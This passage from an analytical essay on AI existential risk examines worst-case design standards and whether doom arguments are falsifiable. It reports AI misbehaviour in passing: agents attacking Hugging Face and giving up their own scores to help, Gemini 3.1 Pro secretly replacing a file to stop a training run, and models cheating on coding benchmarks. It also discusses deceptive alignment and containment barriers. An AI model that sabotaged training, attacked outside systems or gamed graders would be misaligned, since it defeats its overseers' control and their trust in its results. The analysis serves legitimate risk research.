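Ord and colleagues accept some remaining risk if it is small enough for the stakes, and the formula doesn't require proof that a catastrophe is impossible. They recommend using independent arguments to reduce the risk. If a second analysis also had a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both were flawed would be one in 10,000. The total risk in the example would then fall to about two in a million. The formula also applies to anyone who claims to have met the worst-case standard. If someone offers a proof that the risk is zero, but there is a 1% chance that the proof is flawed and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is still one in 10,000.

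How much a small risk matters depends on how much could be lost. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million loss costs $100 on average, which many companies would accept without further analysis. The same chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) gives a related explanation for why some people worry more about AI than about climate change. Climate researchers have models with some record of success, while researchers of misaligned AI rely on loose analogies and on current systems that may be very different from later ones. Garfinkel suspects that a clearer understanding would probably make people less worried about AI. But until they have it, they can't rule out that it would make them much more worried, so it can be rational to give AI more attention. This is a reason to study AI more, but it doesn't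 settle which designs to reject.

### Does the argument condemn every new technology?

Unforeseen effects alone don't justify the worst-case standard, because every invention has them. If they did, people should have banned printing until someone proved it harmless. At an AI debate quoted in *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates had opposed writing and the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that it was right to go ahead with printing and fire even though nobody foresaw their effects.

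The writer Scott Alexander answers Cowen, who blogs at Marginal Revolution (MR), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax.

Whether history suggests AI is dangerous depends on what people compare it with. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone. Alexander counters that in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species has replaced the one it came from, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*. The record of inventions also has the same weakness as the collider analysis, because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone.

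Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming safety, but it doesn't justify assuming disaster either. He says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His estimate of a 33% chance of human extinction from AI relies on more than this rule. Assigning equal probabilities would be a poor guide to policy, because the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Choosing between "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't" gives 50%, while counting extinction as one of 100 possible futures gives 1%. Alexander rejects the second calculation because those futures need not be equally likely.

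Ord and colleagues consider an extreme version of the objection, in which nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the possibilities cancel out. For advanced AI, people have at least proposed a mechanism, in which a system searches for ways to reach its goal and finds one its designers missed. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* adds that people have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works, whereas AI developers adjust a system until it behaves as they want, without knowing what mechanisms it uses.

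The objection therefore succeeds against the bare claim that unlisted failures exist, since printing presses have them too. It is much weaker against the full argument, because a printing press doesn't look for ways around its safeguards. But this reply depends on premises 2 and 4, and both need evidence about the particular system.

### The unknown effects of refusing

Refusing to build a system, or delaying it, also has effects that nobody can list. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. They object in particular to rules that keep powerful AI in a few hands. If many products depended on one model, a single weakness could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Such rules would also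 leave only researchers at a few companies with the access they need for safety work. A design standard that few developers could meet might have some of the same effects, even though it doesn't directly limit who may build AI.

The two authors also reject probability estimates like those in the formula, because AI risk has no useful set of past cases and no precise model. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

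Worst-case reasoning doesn't require exact probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives one basis for it, "ambiguity-aversion", the view that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" also covers worst cases whose probabilities are unknown, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would justify regulating AI before there is conclusive evidence of an existential threat. But pessimism gives no clear answer if both choices might end in catastrophe, for instance if a rejected AI system would have helped to stop a pandemic. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* presents a more formal difficulty by extending known impossibility results about the precautionary principle to deep uncertainty.

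Competition creates the same problem. Worley assumes that somebody will eventually build artificial general intelligence. If a careful developer rejects a design with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careless one then releases a design with a 30% chance, the rejection has tripled the risk. Yudkowsky acknowledges that caution slows development. The expert in his second dialogue estimates that robust software for a novel project takes at least two years longer or 50% longer than careless software, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic minimum. She also warns that funding a safer competitor could make the careless company rush.

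The best reply is that these drawbacks are reasons to compare risks, not to assume that a flawed design is safe. If every developer would wait, the alternative to the 10% design is a delay, and Worley's comparison applies. If the careless developer will go ahead regardless, the careful one must choose between two dangerous designs, and a rule that rejects both can't be used to tell which is less bad.

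### Why payment firms accept some fraud

Payment firms face intelligent adversaries who constantly look for new loopholes, yet they don't try to stop all fraud. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie estimates that purchases with stolen payment details cost roughly $10–20 billion a year worldwide. A shop could prevent much of the fraud it faces by making every customer buy in person, but it would lose most of its online sales. Businesses therefore treat some fraud as an expense, like rent. A video game seller, whose profit margin may exceed 90%, can tolerate more fraud than a console seller, who has to replace expensive goods.

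One commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* had worked for a consultancy that helped companies prevent identity theft. Many of its clients took far fewer precautions than security experts recommended. The commenter asked whether this was a mistake, since fraud was a tiny part of the clients' costs and was unlikely to become 100 times worse. Another commenter replied that many small holes should make a company less sure that its losses will stay small.

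The comparison works well for AI systems whose failures do limited damage. A bank can limit what a thief takes from one account without knowing how the theft will happen. Yudkowsky's expert accepts this reasoning and says it is often better to fix bugs as they appear if the software can't destroy anything important. The company in the dialogue wants to build drones that buy and sell goods. She asks whether the drones carry so little cash that the company could repay every customer after a total loss, and whether paper receipts would reveal a problem within a day, but neither is the case.

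A developer can limit the damage from a coding agent in the same way, by giving it a copy of the project and keeping a backup. An unlisted failure might then waste only a day's work. But the backup doesn't help if the agent attacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. McKenzie notes a similar problem with identity theft, where businesses can take risks at other people's expense, and sees a role for regulation there. A developer who bears only part of the loss will tolerate more risk than the people who bear the rest.

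### Naming the most dangerous class

Designers may also be able to guard against most of the danger without knowing its details. Many catastrophe scenarios involve deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to behave well during training, as it would before a treacherous turn. Researchers can be right to work on deception even if they are wrong about how it would arise or what it would look like inside the model. Concrete problems are also easier to study than unnamed ones.

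Suppose that 60% of the risk of catastrophe involves deception, and that a new method removes 90% of that risk. The total risk falls by 54%, but 40 of the remaining 46 percentage points come from other failures, so further work on deception would do little. Developers could reduce this problem by designing their methods for at least three very different kinds of failure. They could also define the class of failures they target more broadly, but a definition that included almost everything would give them little idea of what to look for.

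This objection is a strong reason not to neglect known dangers in favour of unknown ones. But it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, since even a small share of the original danger may be too much if the failure is irreversible.

### Search, irreversibility and affordable cost

The worst-case standard is most justified when something is searching for loopholes, one success could do irreversible harm, and designers can remove the opportunity without giving up too much. Particle accelerators meet only the second condition. A disaster there could be irreversible, but nothing in a collision searches for flaws in the safety measures. Physicists can also point to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years. A very low probability of disaster, supported by independent arguments, may therefore be enough. Fraudsters constantly search for loopholes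 in payment systems, but businesses can absorb the losses, so they can choose the level of fraud that costs them least overall.

Almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster, so whether a precaution is justified depends partly on its cost. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) stresses that the precautionary principle, as writers on AI welfare use it, requires only relatively cheap measures. The principle also requires people to judge whether the probability of harm is above a threshold, and they often can't. Designers have the same difficulty when they are unsure whether an agent will search for a way out. They don't need to settle that question before disconnecting a machine from the network if doing so costs almost nothing, but they need much better evidence if it would double the cost of the project.

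The amount of work also depends on how much of the system has to meet the standard. Yudkowsky's expert says that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because nobody could review that much code so carefully. Developers of a coding agent could likewise apply the worst-case standard to the barriers that stop it from copying itself or reaching other companies' computers, and accept an ordinary error rate in its repairs. If adequate barriers would take too much work, they can give the agent less power or not build it.

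## Whether the argument can be falsified

Someone who doubts the unknown-unknowns argument can point to an AI system that has behaved well for years. A defender can reply that its fatal loophole hasn't turned up yet, and could give the same reply after another century. Critics conclude that no evidence could ever count against the argument. Whether they are right depends on which of these claims they have in mind:

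- **The existence claim:** the system has at least one way of failing that nobody has listed.
- **The forecast:** after a capability gain, a system that passed its earlier tests is likely to fail seriously in a way those tests missed.
- **The norm:** people should judge alignment proposals by the worst case.

### What could refute each claim

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All ravens are black" meets this standard because one white raven would refute it, although no number of black ravens can prove it. Finding a white raven would prove the claim "There is a white raven", but years of searching without finding one wouldn't refute it, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places.

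The claim that a loophole exists has the same form as the claim about the white raven. Sonnet 4.6 copied a repair from Django's history, which proved that the benchmark had a loophole, but a thousand clean runs would not have proved that it had none. A single loophole is enough to refute the opposite claim, that a design has none. A developer who claims to meet the worst-case standard therefore takes a large risk of being wrong, while a critic who says that some loophole must exist takes almost none.

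One reader of MIRI's blog extracted predictions from its first post, from 2007, such as that an AI could make money, be charismatic or prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. The reader thought the predictions had aged very well but noted that nothing could have refuted them. For example, if Claude had shown no charisma in 2025, a later AI could still have shown it.

An existence claim becomes refutable once its scope is limited. Anyone can check whether a particular cage contains a white raven. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has a finite number of possible inputs, and a proof could show that none of them produces a stated error. The claim about unlisted failures is irrefutable only while "failure" has no such limits.

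The forecast is different because it is a statement of probability. Popper recognised that no result strictly contradicts such a statement, since a fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row. Scientists have to decide beforehand which results are improbable enough to count as a refutation. Suppose someone gives each new generation of models an 80% chance of a serious unlisted failure. If the generations are independent, the chance of four in a row without one is 0.16%, and most people would give up the forecast after such a run. But the forecaster has to define "generation", "serious" and "unlisted" before the results come in.

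The version of the forecast that predicts an irreversible failure needs earlier tests, because nobody can safely wait to see whether the failure occurs. If capability gains are dangerous because stronger systems reach options that nobody tested, the same mechanism should already be producing smaller failures. If a theory predicts those smaller failures, evidence can count for or against it while people can still act on the result.

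The worst-case standard is a norm, so it is neither true nor false, but people can judge it by its consequences. Popper judged his own rules of scientific method this way, treating them as conventions. For example, researchers could give ten teams the worst-case standard and another ten a target failure rate, with equal budgets. They could then have a stronger model attack all the designs, and count each group's failures and the useful designs it had rejected.

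A norm can be sensible even if the forecast behind it is unproven, as when a builder installs fire doors without expecting a fire. But its defenders can't answer doubts about the forecast by pointing out that unlisted failures surely exist.

### The coworker's cookies

Barnett and colleagues direct the charge of unfalsifiability at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its forecast that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They call a theory about AI training "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, though they don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They think the theory would most naturally predict that people would sometimes catch today's models plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens.

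Yudkowsky and Soares hold that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's goals, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could lead someone to share food, including poisoning everyone, and perhaps most of them aren't generous. But nobody takes the possibility of poisoning seriously without specific evidence.

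The cookie example is a good answer to anyone who dismisses friendly behaviour as evidence but is still confident that the motives behind it are bad. It is less convincing as a reason to trust future AI. People trust cookies from coworkers because coworkers have shared them countless times and hardly anyone has died, but AI systems that could take over have no such record. The theory that the cookies are poisoned can also be tested, since a suspicious colleague could send one to a laboratory. Testers can likewise give a model a chance to misbehave and read its reasoning, which is how they learned that Gemini 3.1 Pro had secretly replaced a file to stop a training run.

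Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. They say the two foresaw neither the current kind of language model nor how easily such capable systems could be made to behave in a friendly way, yet insisted that their theory had always been compatible with both. Barnett and colleagues compare this method to theology rather than to belief in a flat Earth, which they say is false but at least starts from observations.

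The two sides even cite some of the same incidents as evidence. The book's online appendix lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", among signs that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all the listed behaviours are distinctly human, and that Hitler was human too. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies that the model GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is an alien drive, and that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, given what people did under the Nazis. These incidents can't settle the dispute until somebody says in advance how human or alien a behaviour must be to count against either theory.

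The three critics have a commercial interest in the question. They founded Mechanize, which builds and sells simulated work tasks, currently for software engineering, to leading AI companies. A program grades a model's work on each task, and the grades serve as rewards in training. Mechanize said at its launch that it wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy". In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026) reported that Google then completed a deal for the company's staff. Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August.

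Their interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Their company grades coding agents, so it presumably sees how often agents find loopholes in its tasks. A full count would test premise 1 much better than more anecdotes.

### Endpoints and paths

Barnett had made a related complaint in 2024, in an online discussion of MIRI's public communications. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that if they understood enough to justify such confidence, they should also be able to make new predictions about the years before the disaster. Others added that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky, and that people who forecast how many infections COVID-19 would cause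 within five months also had a figure for two months.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky replies that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. His defenders gave several examples. Someone who can't predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can still be sure that it will beat them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is $2^{-60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, because birds do, long before anyone could have described an aeroplane.

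Barnett accepts that some endpoints are easier to predict, but says these forecasts rest on strong evidence or well-tested theory. Chemists, for instance, have good reasons to expect a reaction to settle into a particular state. He has seen no comparable reason to expect AI development to end in one particular state however people go about it. He also finds the chess comparison unclear. It seems to assume that all AI systems play as one side and all people as the other, that the AI wants to win, and that one side's gain is the other's loss.

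A forecast of an endpoint normally implies something about the path, even if it leaves most of the path open. A climate forecast for 2100 comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Physicists can't predict when a single atom will decay, but they can predict that about half of a million atoms with a one-minute half-life will decay in the first minute. Defenders of the unknown-unknowns argument could similarly estimate the chance that the next exploit will be of a new kind, without naming it, by using the Good–Turing method. So their reply justifies not describing the unlisted failures, but it doesn't justify failing to estimate how often new ones will appear.

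### When both theories predict the same thing

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress and shares many of MIRI's worries, defended MIRI in a different way. He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a pessimist and an optimist expect the same events until it is too late to act, nothing that happens before then can favour either theory, so the optimist's is as untestable as the pessimist's.

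Bayesian statistics makes the point precise. Let $D$ be the theory that advanced AI will end in disaster, $S$ the theory that it will not, and $E$ a new observation. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid S)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the next chatbot has a 99% chance of being polite to its users under both theories. The ratio is then 1, so seeing a polite chatbot doesn't change the odds of disaster. They stay at 4 to 1 for someone who started at 80%, and at 1 to 4 for someone who started at 20%. Even a thousand polite chatbots wouldn't change these odds if each was equally likely under both theories.

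But small differences can add up. If each of 50 independent observations is 1.1 times as likely under $D$ as under $S$, together they multiply the odds of disaster by about 117. Anyone who calls the two theories untestable against each other should first check that the likelihood ratio is 1 for everything people could observe, not only for polite chatbots.

Suppose $D$ gives a 60% chance that the next model will fail in a way its testers had not listed, and $S$ gives 30%. Someone who thinks disaster is 20% likely should raise that to 33% if the model fails this way and lower it to 12.5% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 20%. To be consistent, anyone who counts such a failure as evidence for disaster must also count its absence as evidence against it.

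One critic in the 2024 discussion applied this rule to MIRI, whose staff seemed to have become more confident over the years. If observations had made them so, the critic argued, different observations would have made them less confident, so their theory must have been testable all along. Another participant answered that people can also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do, without new observations. A third had become more pessimistic partly from watching flaws emerge in other researchers' plans, and predicted from this that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment.

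The two theories are equally untestable only if they make the same predictions. As one of Kokotajlo's opponents pointed out, a theory that the sky is green could turn out to be wrong, but a theory that it is either green or not green could not. A pessimist who says that models may be either friendly or hostile before the disaster is closer to the theory that allows any colour.

A vague theory still loses credibility when a more specific one predicts the results better. Suppose the optimist gives each model a 99% chance of being friendly and the pessimist gives it 50%. Observing a friendly model then favours the optimist's theory by about 2 to 1, and observing a hostile one favours the pessimist's by 50 to 1. If the models are independent, ten friendly ones favour the optimist's theory by more than 900 to 1. After that run, it would be better to criticise the pessimist's theory for predicting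 worse than the optimist's than for being untestable.

Kokotajlo thinks talk of falsifiability is also useful for judging people by whether they look for predictions on which they differ from others and bet on them. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual on this, but below some other people who worry about AI. Barnett told Kokotajlo that he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's views "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. The charge therefore applies to how some people have made the case for worry, while others have made a similar case that people can check.

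### Hard to check does not mean false

Some claims are impossible to test in principle, and others are only hard to test with current means, but either kind can be true. If no available observation can separate a claim from its opposite, untestability can't be evidence against the claim, because it would be evidence against the opposite too. It is reasonable to be suspicious of high confidence in something nobody can check, whether it is an 80% forecast of extinction or a confident assurance that all will be well.

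People still have good reasons to ignore many untestable claims. A conspiracy theorist, for example, can always explain why the evidence is missing. Missing evidence counts against a claim to the extent that we would expect to see that evidence if the claim were true. A commenter on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that we should expect little evidence here, because the dangerous behaviours may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about later models even if current ones can't do it. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

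That complaint is fair, since critics can't reasonably ask for experiments and then reject all of them as contrived. But an argument that a model could deceive its trainers, or an experiment set up to make one do so, shows only that deception is possible. That supports the existence claim but doesn't put a number on the forecast's "likely".

Someone was asked what would show that worrying about alignment had been unnecessary. They gave the obvious answer, which was that superintelligence arrives while the alignment problem is still unsolved and nothing very bad happens. They compared this test to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded.

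### Why a model may not settle it

A theoretical model might provide a safer test. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a model would have to contain to test the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this hypothesis "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

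Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has pointed it straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate the rest of it is. They then work out what a model would have to include to test each step of an argument that AI would cause human extinction.

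| Step in the argument | What a model needs in order to test it | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | Concepts such as "harm" are not simple built-in labels | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with a flawed goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
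| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space with no people |
| A powerful agent can get round restrictions | At least one way round them, such as copying itself or exploiting something its designer did not know about | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

The last step covers unlisted failures. Kovarik and colleagues count unforeseen actions among the ways around a restriction, because people don't fully understand physics or know everything that follows from the laws they have found.

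For a rigorous answer, the model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, yet simple enough for outstanding experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world, which has all the other features. Each requirement seems to make the model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets them all would be extremely hard to analyse. Experiments might require building more and more powerful AI. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods.

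This is a suspicion about complexity, not a proof that no workable model exists. If it is right, optimists would be equally unable to prove that the risk is absent. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimization, which may never be achievable, so people could still test the more modest forecast about the next capability gain.

Kovarik and colleagues also suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models could handle. The part about unforeseen actions looks well suited to this, because an experimenter can add features to an environment without telling the agent's designer. They consider the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to exploit the game by going in circles, a limited natural example.

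### Observations that would count

A rival forecast is that future failures will mostly resemble earlier ones and repairs will keep up with them. The two forecasts should imply different results well before any catastrophe.

| What to observe | Counts for the forecast | Counts against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of exploit, in categories chosen beforehand | New kinds keep appearing with each stronger model | New kinds become rare and stay rare when stronger models arrive |
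| Repairs that developers leave unchanged | They stop working on the next model | They still work on the next model |
| Whole classes of failure held back from the developers | Audits and repairs miss them | Audits and repairs catch them |
| The first known case of a dangerous behaviour | The model is already skilful and hides it | Clumsy attempts come well before skilful ones |
| Behaviour when a model has no sign that anyone is checking | It is worse than in tests, and the gap grows with capability | It matches behaviour in tests |
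| The worst incident in each generation | It exceeds what the safeguards were built to contain | The safeguards contain it |

The evidence so far is mixed. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which got past OpenAI's barriers, agents gave up their own scores to help the attack. This may be a new kind of failure, depending on how failures are categorised. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating counts against the forecast, because it is the sort of early warning that optimists expect. OpenAI also predicted correctly that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, except perhaps very rarely.

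The evidence on repairs is weaker than it looks because neither example tests a repair on a more capable model. KataGo's defences lost to new attacks, but the attackers changed while the defended program became no more capable. The automated researchers' repairs worked on hidden benchmarks, but only on the same small model and for failures the researchers already knew about. A direct test would fix the repair procedure, apply it unchanged to the next model, and count how often the old failure or a similar one returns.

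Such tests are informative only if testers recognise failures when they occur. Suppose the forecast gives each generation an 80% chance of a new kind of serious failure, and its rival gives 30%. If testers recognise every failure, finding a new kind in each of three generations favours the forecast by about 19 to 1, and finding none in all three favours the rival by about 43 to 1. If testers notice a new kind only half the time, finding one in each generation still favours the forecast by about 19 to 1, but finding none favours the rival by less than 3 to 1.

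The table covers only failures that people survive. If the worst failures came from something that appears only above a certain level of capability, even perfect records from earlier models would leave the likelihood ratio close to 1.

### What each side has committed to

Barnett and colleagues make definite claims about the period before any catastrophe. They expect people to notice and correct problems along the way. They think training shapes behaviour predictably, just as someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. They also say that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking and sycophancy. A serious failure without a precedent, or one that kept returning after repeated repairs, would count against these claims.

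But Barnett and colleagues don't specify how close a precedent has to be. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, had a clear precedent in agents that cheat automatic scorers, but much less of one in hundreds of agents working together. Barnett and colleagues also don't say how many failed repairs would change their minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares firmly predict that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people trained it, but they are much less definite about what should happen before then. Wentworth claims that a solution which isn't robust is certain to fail in a new domain. A single survivor would refute this, but only if somebody decides beforehand which solutions are robust. Otherwise defenders can call any survivor robust, and the claim becomes true by definition.

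Other people who worry about AI have made claims that are easier to falsify. Cotra forecast that within six months agents could sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and evaluators could test for that ability. The person who made the comparison with the gun would be more optimistic if progress needed more computing power than the current trend implies, or if algorithms improved slowly despite the wide use of capable coding software. Those observations would be better evidence of how much time people have than of whether a design that works now will still work after the next capability gain.

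In these exchanges, neither side gives a probability that the next generation of models will fail in a new way, or proposes categories for deciding what counts as new. Neither says how many clean generations, or failed repairs, would change its mind.
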